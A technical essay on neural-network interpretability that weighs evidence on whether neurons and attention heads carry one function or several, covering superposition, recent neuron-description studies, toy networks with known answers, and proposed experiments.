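The best-known example is a neuron in layer 4e. Olah and colleagues studied it with feature visualisation, which repeatedly alters an image to raise a neuron's activation. The images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. They concluded that the neuron responds to all of these and explicitly denied that it responds to something cats and cars have in common.

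Their other example is a circuit that starts with a car neuron in layer 4c, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal goes to several neurons that seemed to respond mainly to dogs, rather than to a pure car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it saved neurons, because a later layer can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

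For this to work, a later neuron must pick out the car from the combination of dog neurons. Suppose a car gives three dog neurons the activations (1, 1, 0), a poodle gives them (1, 0, 1), and a terrier gives them (0, 1, 1). A later neuron that computes ReLU(d₁ + d₂ − d₃ − 1) outputs 1 for the car and 0 for either dog. If no later neuron does anything like this, the network has not stored the car in the combination, and the neurons just respond to both cars and dogs.

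*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, found the circuit with Olah in 2019, has never seen another like it and knows of no other published example. The argument does not show that superposition is absent from real networks, but it removes the original example, the circuit for which Olah and colleagues introduced the term.

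### V shapes and front views

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, describes how Cammarata's team reinterpreted the neurons in both examples. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so feature visualisation tends to add fur and whiskers to an image even when the neuron mainly responds to something else. The team kept the activations of the generated images closer to those that real photographs produce. They also looked for images that make the neuron's input as negative as possible.

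The cat-and-car neuron then appeared to respond to V-shaped outlines, such as a fox's pointed face, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels had the opposite effect. The "dog" neurons in the car circuit appeared to respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera.

If this is right, the cat-and-car neuron was an example of the level-of-description problem. "Responds to V-shaped outlines" is short, and it covers flames and water jets, which are not on the original list. This description also shows that researchers could conclude little from the earlier failed search for "sleekness" in such a neuron.

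The neuron could still respond separately to V shapes and to fur, which would also explain the furry legs in the original images. The three images in the table would help distinguish between the possible explanations.

| Image | V shapes only | V shapes and fur | Cats and car fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jet of flame | Active | Active | Inactive |
| A close-up of a cat's fur | Inactive | Active | Active |
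| A car with a rounded front | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The response to flames is evidence against the last column, but it does not distinguish between the other two. Olah and colleagues tested InceptionV1's curve detectors more strictly. They showed the neurons artificial curves at many angles, identified the algorithm in the weights, and built a working copy by setting the weights by hand. The same tests would show whether V shapes fully explain the cat-and-car neuron.

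### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new uses during training that are related to its existing ones. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Under superposition, the combination of features in a neuron should be more or less arbitrary, because any two features can share a neuron if they rarely occur together, whereas in Cammarata's account there is a reason for each new use of a neuron.

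Recursive generalization is a third possibility, in which a neuron has several related uses but no single operation with a short description unites them. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense, but no simple rule covers both. The neuron's history also does not predict its next use very well. A neuron that responds to "do it yourself" might extend to home repairs, flat-pack furniture or self-published magazines.

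People can easily see such connections where there are none. Leiphone describes a neuron whose responses start with rapeseed flowers and extend to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. If every concept has 20 close neighbours, three steps can lead to as many as 8,000 concepts. Someone who sees only the finished neuron could probably connect almost any two things it responds to.

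Records from training are better evidence, because they show whether "diy" came before "do it yourself". Cammarata has watched neurons develop during training and reports seeing the same pattern everywhere. Another useful control would be to measure how often people find an equally convincing path between two random concepts.

### Less room, broader neurons

In the original InceptionV1, Cammarata and colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata now blames this on weak tools and an architecture that made the later layers learn badly. He added standard architectural improvements, kept the network's size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

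Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars of every kind, rather than combining unrelated things. In larger networks, these neurons split into neurons for particular kinds of car. A list of car models would be too narrow a description of the broad neuron, just as a list of breeds was for the floppy-ear detector.

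Leiphone describes a more extreme experiment in which Cammarata reduced layer 3b from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. This layer has no residual stream that would let information bypass it. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

These results are direct evidence about superposition, because the hypothesis predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated features. But the prediction applies only to sparse features, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Curves are common in photographs, so an early vision layer may be a poor place to look for superposition. A language model handles thousands of names and facts that each occur rarely, so shrinking its MLP blocks would be a harder test of Cammarata's claim.

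### What the 90% counts

Cammarata's best-known figure concerns Qwen3-32B, a language model. Neurons in models of this type compute two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and combine them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth variant of the ReLU, so g acts as a gate. When g is well above zero, the gate is open and the activation has the same sign as u. Cammarata calls each sign a pole. In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

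The share of whole neurons with one job must be lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole. Many of these neurons would still have two jobs, because the positive and negative poles can respond to different subjects.

Cammarata stresses that the figure depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, while its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations looked unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text. A researcher must also decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters little and that it is more important to know why things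 share a neuron.

The contrast with the earlier result for GPT-2, where explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for fewer than 2% of neurons, is therefore less dramatic than it looks. Suppose a neuron activates at 10 on one token in a thousand, always for the same reason, and is randomly either 0.5 or −0.5 on all other tokens. The strong activations contribute 0.1 to the average squared activation and the weak ones 0.25. A perfect explanation of the strong activations would capture only 29% of the variation, so the neuron would fail the older test even though it has one main function.

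### Describing neurons by their circuits

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, covers a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router selects a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) identified a neuron's functions from the circuits around it, because texts on different subjects can activate a neuron for the same reason. They traced which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later ones used the result, then grouped similar subcircuits into modes.

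Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that influenced the model far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The two modes could be related, since tornadoes occur in Colorado, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A neuron with one function can have several modes. A floppy-ear detector might get its input from a spaniel neuron on some images and from a beagle neuron on others, and the two cases would look like different subcircuits. So finding only one mode is good evidence of a single function, but finding several is weaker evidence against it.

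The number of modes also depends on how readily the method groups subcircuits together. Random directions in activation space are a useful comparison because there is no reason to expect each one to have a single function. If they had as few modes as neurons do, the low number would reflect the method more than the neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines.

An earlier automated method, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), found more modes. It uses several language-model agents to describe neurons. One agent reads the texts that activate a neuron most and lists every plausible reason for the activation. Another splits these reasons into simple conditions, and a third groups the conditions by meaning. Across the layers tested, neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

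A final agent rewrites each group's description to better predict the neuron's activations. This raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by 0.05 to 0.10, but it never changed the number of groups. The method therefore does not test whether one broader description would predict the activations just as well. Liu and colleagues mention a neuron with one group for causation in context and another for the use of prepositions. A phrase such as "because of" belongs to both, so the two groups might be one function. NeuronScope starts by collecting every plausible reason, while Tigges and colleagues weigh each mode by its effect on the model, so the two methods would probably give different totals even for the same neuron.

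### How good are the descriptions?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions, which they then tested in three ways.

They first gave a description to another model, the judge, which had to decide whether a passage would activate the neuron. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 passages in a collection of 100,000, and the judge is right about 95% of both kinds. It will correctly identify about 95 of the 100, but also pick out about 4,995 passages that do not activate the neuron. The description is useful, but much less precise than the 95% suggests.

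They also used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Removing the neuron made the model's predictions worse, and substituting the simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this was recoverable, the simulation would recover about 0.006. Unlike the detection test, this test measures whether the description captures what affects the model's predictions.

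In the third test, a model used the description to write new text, some of which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The description therefore covered cases its author had not seen, as a good general description should.

None of these tests shows that a neuron has one function. A description such as "responds to poetry and dice" could also help a judge recognise the right passages, simulate the activations and write a text that activates the neuron strongly. The tests show that a description is accurate, but someone still has to decide whether it gives a rule or a list.

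### One name for two facts

Another way to count a neuron's functions is to look at its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. The neuron pushes the model's output in a fixed direction, whatever activates it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. They interpreted the neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens and checked the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

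If poetry and dice shared a neuron by chance, as can happen in superposition, the neuron's output vector might contain a bit of each. Every mention of dice would then also push the model toward poetry until other neurons cancelled the error. Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that this is rare, but a neuron could still have many unrelated triggers as long as its output vector has one meaning.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, makes the name "John" more likely when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it contributes "John" through the reverse of its output vector.

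The neuron has a single function in these two cases when judged by its output, because it adds "John" in both. Later components receive the same vector and don't need information about which John is meant. It is unclear whether the neuron also has a single function when judged by its input. Earlier layers may already have computed the answer "John" by layer 28, and the neuron may simply strengthen it, in which case it would have a single function on the input side too. Alternatively, it may detect password crackers and Gospels separately, and so store two facts that happen to have the same answer.

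Other questions could separate these accounts.

| Question | Answer | If the neuron reads "the answer is John" | If it reads the two subjects separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Beatle wrote "Imagine"? | John Lennon | Active | Inactive |
| Who wrote the first Gospel? | Matthew | Inactive | Active, if it responds to Gospels in general |
| Who wrote the fourth Gospel? | John | Active | Active |

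Another test would be to remove single directions from the neuron's input weights, as Avrahamy and colleagues did. If removing the direction for password crackers left the response to the Gospel intact, the neuron would have two ways of producing "John".

Even if the two ways proved to be separate, the neuron would not fit the usual picture of superposition. Features that share a neuron normally interfere with each other because they need different outputs. These features need the same output, so the network can combine them without interference.

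When Shone and Dunlap also looked at whole facts, they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The John neuron may therefore supply only part of the evidence for the answer. A neuron can have a clear function of its own and still be only one part of the larger function that recalls the fact.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

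Tigges and colleagues also argue that neurons are sparse, meaning few of them matter at any one time. For each token, they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objected that this number comes from a single model. It allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to stay within that limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those without separate experts).

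The study also qualifies the original figure. Tigges and colleagues tested a model with one expert that is always on, and they left that expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%.

These numbers matter to anyone who hopes to explain a prediction neuron by neuron, because an explanation with 286,000 descriptions would be long even if each description were short. But they give little evidence of how many functions each neuron has. A neuron that serves seven unrelated features, each occurring on one token in a hundred, would be active on about 7% of tokens, so it could be very polysemantic and still look sparse.

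Another objection is that the neurons in an expert look selective partly because the router sends them only some of the tokens. A neuron is selective if few distinct tokens account for its strongest activations. One that seems to respond only to verbs may never have received a noun. When inneratom-ai used a standard clustering method instead of the router to group the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. It plans a labelling study of Cammarata's 90%.

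Sparse circuits of neurons were not a new discovery either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had reported in January that circuits of MLP neurons can be as small and accurate as circuits of SAE features. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". Their main measure was

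faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

The score is the model's preference for the right verb when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activation. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons from the full model eliminated almost all of its preference for the right verb.

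Neurons looked worse than SAEs in earlier studies partly because those studies measured the MLP block's output instead of its neurons' activations. The output is a vector in the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special status, whereas the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

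This is some evidence against the superposition hypothesis's claim that the network spreads each feature over a great many neurons. It does not show that each neuron serves only one feature, because the sentences test only grammar. A neuron could help with plural verbs in these sentences and do something unrelated when the network processes a recipe.

### Unusual text

The same concern applies to the full distribution if it leaves out unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire researchers used and suggests testing their descriptions on harder ones. These include invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, random strings of words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

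If a description worked on web text but failed on these inputs, the neuron might have an additional function that ordinary text rarely requires, or its one function might be broader than the description. These two cases are hard to tell apart even on ordinary text. For example, the Titanic neuron's activations before "boat" at first looked like a separate function.

A neuron may respond to random words only because they put the network in an unnatural state. The response would then show a limit of the description, but not a function that the network uses. Prompts that people actually write, including malicious ones, would be a fairer test.

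### Neurons without superposition, residual stream with it

Most of the figures in this dispute, including the 90% estimate, the 95% detection rate and the 73% recovery, show that people or language models can describe much of what neurons do. A polysemantic neuron with a short list of features could do well on all three. The retrained vision networks, the missing reader in the car circuit and the 1% figure for unrelated outputs bear more directly on superposition, because they differ from what we would expect if the superposition hypothesis were true.

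Conversely, a neuron with unrelated functions need not be evidence of superposition, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes that a well-trained transformer near its full capacity uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than the superposition saved. The residual stream also needs compression more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 small, for example, it has 768 dimensions, but 36,864 neurons across the 12 MLP blocks write to it, so their output vectors could not all be at right angles to each other even if every neuron had exactly one function.

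Linsefors also points out that VPD, the weight decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues, found fewer MLP parts in use than there were MLP neurons. If the neurons stored many more features than there were neurons, we might expect more parts than neurons. However, this evidence depends on the decomposition, which captured the model's behaviour imperfectly.

On this view, a network is still hard to understand from its weights even when its neurons are interpretable. Turner and colleagues study interference weights, which are connections between interpretable parts that do nothing useful or even do harm. They arise because so many parts pass information through the same small residual stream. Two parts can have a strong connection in the weights even if they are never active together.

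Suppose a neuron for Colorado writes the vector (1, 0) and one for chess writes (0.6, 0.8). A later neuron with input weights of (1, 0) receives 1 from the Colorado neuron and 0.6 from the chess neuron at full activation. If the later neuron's threshold is 0.7, chess alone never activates it and its only function concerns Colorado, but someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that it has two functions.

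## Tests on networks whose answer is known

We can't be certain whether a method is right about the line-width head or the cat-and-car neuron, because we don't have a known answer to compare its result with. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that even for a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, whether it has one function or several depends on whether we sort animals into mammals and non-mammals or by species.

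Researchers should therefore test a method on networks where they know the answer before they trust it on a language model. They can build a network that implements a program they have written, or choose a task simple enough that they can calculate what a good solution has to compute.

### Networks built from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The compiler turns operations that change the value at each position separately into MLP blocks, and operations that select positions and average a value over them into attention heads.

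For example, one program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Given "xacx", an MLP block writes 1, 0, 0, 1, and an attention head averages these values to get 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The head's function is known because the program defines it.

The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues add it by training a matrix that compresses the stream into fewer dimensions while the other weights stay fixed. The compressed networks dropped variables that the program did not need and stored less important ones in superposition. The head still follows the same program, so if a method finds a second function for it after compression, that result probably comes from superposition in the stream rather than from the head itself.

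Compiled weights are unrealistic, since most of them are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to follow known programs. During training, they replaced values from one input with the corresponding values from another, in both the program and the network, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. Parts of the network with no counterpart in the program could still help compute the output, so they also swapped values in those parts and penalised any change in the output.

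InterpBench has 86 networks with known answers. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which matter, did better than three of the others and about as well as EAP-IG, one of the attribution methods that Li and Subramani used. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits researchers had identified by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and one of those three methods.

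Tests on these networks also confirm a problem with zero ablation. Mean ablation changed the output only when applied to parts in the planted circuit, but zero ablation of other parts changed it too, probably because the training allows those parts to add a constant vector.

These scores measure whether a method finds the right connections, not whether it describes what a component does. Each network also runs only one algorithm. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks have too few features to show superposition.

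Evan Anders (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, tried to fill this gap by training one network to contain several known circuits that all pass through the same MLP block. Anders hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons but did not get to check. It may not have, because a block has many neurons and training could have given each circuit its own. The circuits used separate attention heads, so no head had several planted functions. Two of the four tasks involved parentheses, and their circuits might share a quantity such as the number of open brackets, in which case a neuron that tracked it would serve two tasks with one function.

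### Five attention units in two heads

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers built a case of superposition among attention heads. They computed the combined output of five attention units, each with a random attention pattern and a random OV circuit, then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce it.

The smaller model learns a pair of numbers, mᵢ, for each unit, which sets how much of the unit goes into each head. It uses the same numbers to mix the attention patterns and the OV circuits. If Aᵢ is unit i's attention pattern and Vⱼ is what unit j's OV circuit would copy from each position, the two heads together produce

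Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢ · mⱼ) AᵢVⱼ

followed by a ReLU. The terms where i and j are equal are the five original units. All the other terms are interference, in which one unit's attention determines what another unit copies. If the five pairs form the pentagon from the first section, each original unit has a weight of 1, and the unwanted combinations have weights of 0.31 or −0.81.

The trained pairs formed a pattern much like those in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, but this depended on sparsity. When the OV circuits were dense (few of their entries were zero), the researchers tended not to see superposition.

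He and colleagues cite this model as a direct demonstration of superposition among attention heads. It shows that two heads can approximate five unrelated units, but not that a transformer would learn to do so. The smaller model receives precomputed attention patterns, whereas a real head must compute its own from queries and keys. A mixture of patterns can also contain negative weights, which are impossible in a real head. Still, the model would be a good test for decomposition methods, because the right answer is five units and no general description could cover them.

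The small attention model from the first section, an earlier Anthropic model, shows why knowing the task is not enough. Researchers at first described it as a case of superposition. It had to learn rules such as "after 0 … 1, predict 4" and "after 0 … 2, predict 5", where the dots stand for other tokens. Attending to the 0 does not determine whether a head should predict 4 or 5, so the task seemed to require many heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains how two heads can learn any number of these rules.

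| Text | First head | Second head | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | Attends to 1 and raises the score of 4 | Attends to 0 and does nothing | 4 |
| 1, with no 0 before it | Attends to 1 and raises the score of 4 | Attends to 1 and lowers the score of 4 | No preference |

Each head performs a fragment of the function "predict 4 after 1, but only if there was a 0". Trained models did not divide the work this neatly, and each head took some of the rules. The researchers had chosen the rules, but they still had to work out the mechanism. After they worked it out for a simpler version with two heads, they were no longer certain that superposition was the best description of their original example.

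A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread considers a training penalty that should split independent rules like these into separate heads, but keep induction in a single head if its matching and copying use mostly separate parts of the residual stream. Researchers could test this on networks with planted rules and planted induction.

### A toy model that only seemed to use superposition

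A network computes in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. A toy model from 2025 seemed to do this, computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's good performance came from something else.

The model has 100 inputs, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1, and should compute the ReLU of each. The obvious solution is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the others. Half of the nonzero inputs are positive, and their average square is 1/3, so ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 1/6 whenever its input is nonzero. The average over all 100 functions is then 1/12 (about 0.083). The trained model had a lower error than this on sparse inputs.

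In the original model, the inputs also bypass the neurons through a residual stream, and the full target is x + ReLU(x). Each input enters the stream along a random direction. These directions are not quite at right angles, so the stream delivers WᵀWx instead of x, where W contains the directions. The neurons have to make up the difference, which changes their target to

ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WᵀW

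and I is the identity matrix. The mixing matrix M adds a little of each input to the targets for the others.

When Bhagat and colleagues trained the neurons with M set to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. To test whether M had only helped training find a good solution, they also took a model trained with M and continued training it without M. Its error immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution. Strengthening M improved performance up to a point. The neurons also read and wrote mostly along the 50 directions in which M was most strongly positive.

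A smaller example shows how mixing can help. Suppose a network has two inputs but only one neuron, and each example has one input at 1 or −1 and the other at 0. Mixing adds half of each input to the other's target, far more than in the real model, so the target for (1, 0) is (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). The table gives the squared error, averaged over the four examples.

| What the neuron does | Error without mixing | Error with mixing |
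|---|---|---|
| Computes one function and ignores the other | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Responds equally to both inputs | 0.25 | 0.19 |

With mixing, the shared neuron's error is below 0.25, the lowest error one neuron can achieve without mixing. The error is lower because mixing makes the two targets more alike. The neuron outputs (0.75, 0.75) whichever input is 1, so it does not distinguish the two inputs, and its lower error is not evidence that it computes more than one function.

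Good performance is therefore evidence of superposition only if researchers have ruled out other causes. Looking at the weights would not have revealed the mistake in the 2025 model, because several neurons contributed to each function, as we would expect if the model were computing in superposition.

The explanation is incomplete, which is why the title includes "probably". Bhagat and colleagues built a solution by hand from M alone. It performed better than the obvious solution and followed a pattern similar to the trained model's as they varied the strength of M, but it did not perform as well as the trained model.

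### Measuring how features share neurons

Computation in superposition is still possible despite the failure of one toy model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calculates the best solution for a network that has to add up the squares of many independent inputs with too few neurons. The solution gives the most important inputs a full dimension each and ignores the least important. The inputs in between share dimensions if they are sparse enough.

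They measure how much of a dimension each feature has with its capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ lists the weights from feature i to each neuron. Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, and the five capacities add up to the two available dimensions.

Capacity can distinguish polysemanticity with superposition from polysemanticity without it. In the multiplication network, some neurons track x + y and others track x − y. Across one neuron of each kind, x has weights (1, 1) and y has weights (1, −1). These weight vectors are at right angles, so x and y each have a capacity of 1, which correctly rules out superposition even though each neuron responds to both x and y. But this does not show that "tracks the sum" is a better description of the first neuron than "responds to x and to y", because a researcher has to choose the features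 before calculating their capacities.

A neuron can also separate features by how strongly it responds, which the earlier account of neurons left out. Anthropic gives the example of a neuron whose activation x is 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C. Later weights and biases can turn this one number into three scores:

| Activation | Score for A: x | Score for B: 3x − 3 | Score for C: 5x − 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
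| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The right feature always has the highest score, but this works only if the features never occur together. Anthropic saw something similar in a small language model that had no route around the MLP block and was trained to use very few neurons at a time. One neuron responded weakly to personal pronouns and strongly to the "m" in "diplomacy". The model predicted words such as "was" after a weak response and "acy" after a strong one. A method based only on the direction of a neuron's output would miss this difference.

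### Independent processes in shared heads

In the networks described so far, researchers chose which functions would share a component, or at least forced some of them to share. Researchers can also plant independent functions and let training determine which, if any, share a component. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on sequences from five hidden processes that run in parallel. Each process emits a symbol at every step, and the network receives the five symbols as a single token, with no indication that the token has parts. Three processes have three symbols each and two have four, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens.

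The researchers can calculate what information about the past an ideal predictor needs. Representing the five processes as one large system would take 242 dimensions, while representing each separately takes 10, two per process. When the processes were independent, the trained network used about 10 dimensions and represented the processes in subspaces at right angles to one another, so its features are known and are not in superposition.

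*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, another 2026 study, used networks like these to test whether the attention heads are as separate as the subspaces. A head may specialise in one process, but it may instead combine with other heads to handle one process or serve several at once.

The mathematics of a single process helps explain why. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied a family of processes in which a token n steps back should count in proportion to λⁿ. The eigenvalue λ depends on how the process moves between its hidden states. If λ is 0.55, tokens one, two and three steps back get weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. A single attention head can produce these weights if its attention fades with distance, and trained heads did this.

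If λ is negative, the weights in the predicted solution alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the network needs a second head that writes in the opposite direction. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head performed worse on these processes, while networks with two heads learned the predicted solution.

Simplex, the research group behind this line of work, predicted in advance how many heads two independent processes would need:

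| λ for the two processes | Predicted number of heads |
|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 |

The last case shows how two heads can share two functions. Suppose head A attends to tokens an even number of steps back and head B to those an odd number of steps back. Both heads write to the subspaces of both processes, but in the second process's subspace, B writes with the opposite sign from A. The table leaves out a constant factor.

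| Steps back | Head A | Head B | Process 1: A + B | Process 2: A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The last two columns are exactly what the two processes require. But someone looking at head A's attention would see only that it skips every other token, which makes no sense for either process. Each head is polysemantic because it serves two independent processes, and it performs only part of each function.

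*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces a quantity called effective subspace attention to recover the last two columns. It combines where the heads attend with what their OV circuits write to a given subspace. In this example, we can write it as

E_p(n) = Σ_h A_h(n) c_{h,p}

where A_h(n) is head h's attention to the token n steps back. The number c_{h,p} is the strength with which its OV circuit writes to the subspace of process p, with a minus sign if it writes in the opposite direction. For process 2, c is 1 for head A and −1 for head B.

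Other arrangements give the same totals. Head A could attend to every earlier token with weights of 0.7ⁿ and write to both subspaces with a strength of 1. Head B could attend to the same tokens as before but write only to the second subspace, with a strength of −2. Head B would then specialise in process 2, but the effective subspace attention for both processes would be unchanged. The study found that the data determine only these totals, and that how they are split among the heads depends on the eigenvalues, the number of heads and the course of training. The number of functions a researcher finds in one head may therefore depend partly on how training happened to go. Researchers could try Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition on these networks, since its parts can span several heads.

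Even in these networks, knowing the processes does not settle how many functions a head has. When λ is 0.7 for both processes, Simplex predicts that one head will serve both. We could say that this head has two functions, because the processes are independent by design. We could also say that it has one, which is to pass on what each earlier token reveals, with 0.7 times the weight for each further step back. This single description is exact and covers both processes. It also implies that the head could serve a third process with the same λ, but not one with a λ of 0.3. By the requirements in the second section, the head has one function if judged by where it attends, but arguably two if judged by its output, because later components can read the two subspaces separately.

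These results may not carry over directly to language models. In the processes Piotrowski and colleagues studied, attention depended almost entirely on distance, whereas many heads in language models attend to positions based on their content.

### The missing benchmark

No published benchmark appears to include components built to behave identically, some with one general function and others with several separate functions, and to score methods on telling them apart. Anders's collection, *polysemantic-benchmarks* (2024), includes both "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" networks, but the first kind performs one task and the second several, so a method could sort them correctly by counting tasks. FIND, a benchmark that Gupta and colleagues mention, scores written descriptions of functions, but the method being tested has access to only inputs and outputs, so it could not distinguish two mechanisms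 that always give the same output.

Compiled networks could provide the missing pairs, since a programmer can write the same behaviour as one rule or as several. Until someone builds these pairs, we won't know how often any method is wrong about whether a component has one function or many.

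## Experiments that would separate the two

No single method can yet show whether a component has one function or several, but running seven experiments on the same component could narrow the answer down considerably. Researchers have tried several of these experiments on neurons but have yet to try most of them on attention heads.

| Experiment | Neurons | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score a general description against a list of cases | Partly done, without a list of equal length | Proposal |
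| 2. Invent contexts that only the general description covers | Partly done | Done for a few narrow behaviours |
| 3. Exchange activations between contexts | Proposal | Done for whole outputs, but not for queries alone |
| 4. Replace the component with one part per function | Done in vision networks | Proposal |
| 5. Activate the functions together | Partly done | Proposal |
| 6. Retrain with more capacity | Done in a vision network | Proposal |
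| 7. Build matched pairs of networks | Proposal | Proposal |

### A general description against a list

A general description of the head that copies names in stories and answers in multiple-choice questions might be "copies the earlier word or label that the text is about to repeat". A rival list might be "copies the next name in stories and the correct option's letter in questions". Both are 13 words long. Researchers should write both descriptions before they see the test texts, then give each one to a judge, who uses it to predict where the head attends. The test texts should include kinds that nobody used when writing the descriptions.

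The equal length matters because longer descriptions have an advantage. Liu and colleagues argue that a single description hides a neuron's mixed triggers and predicts its activations less well than several do. But five descriptions also contain more words than one, which may explain some of their success.

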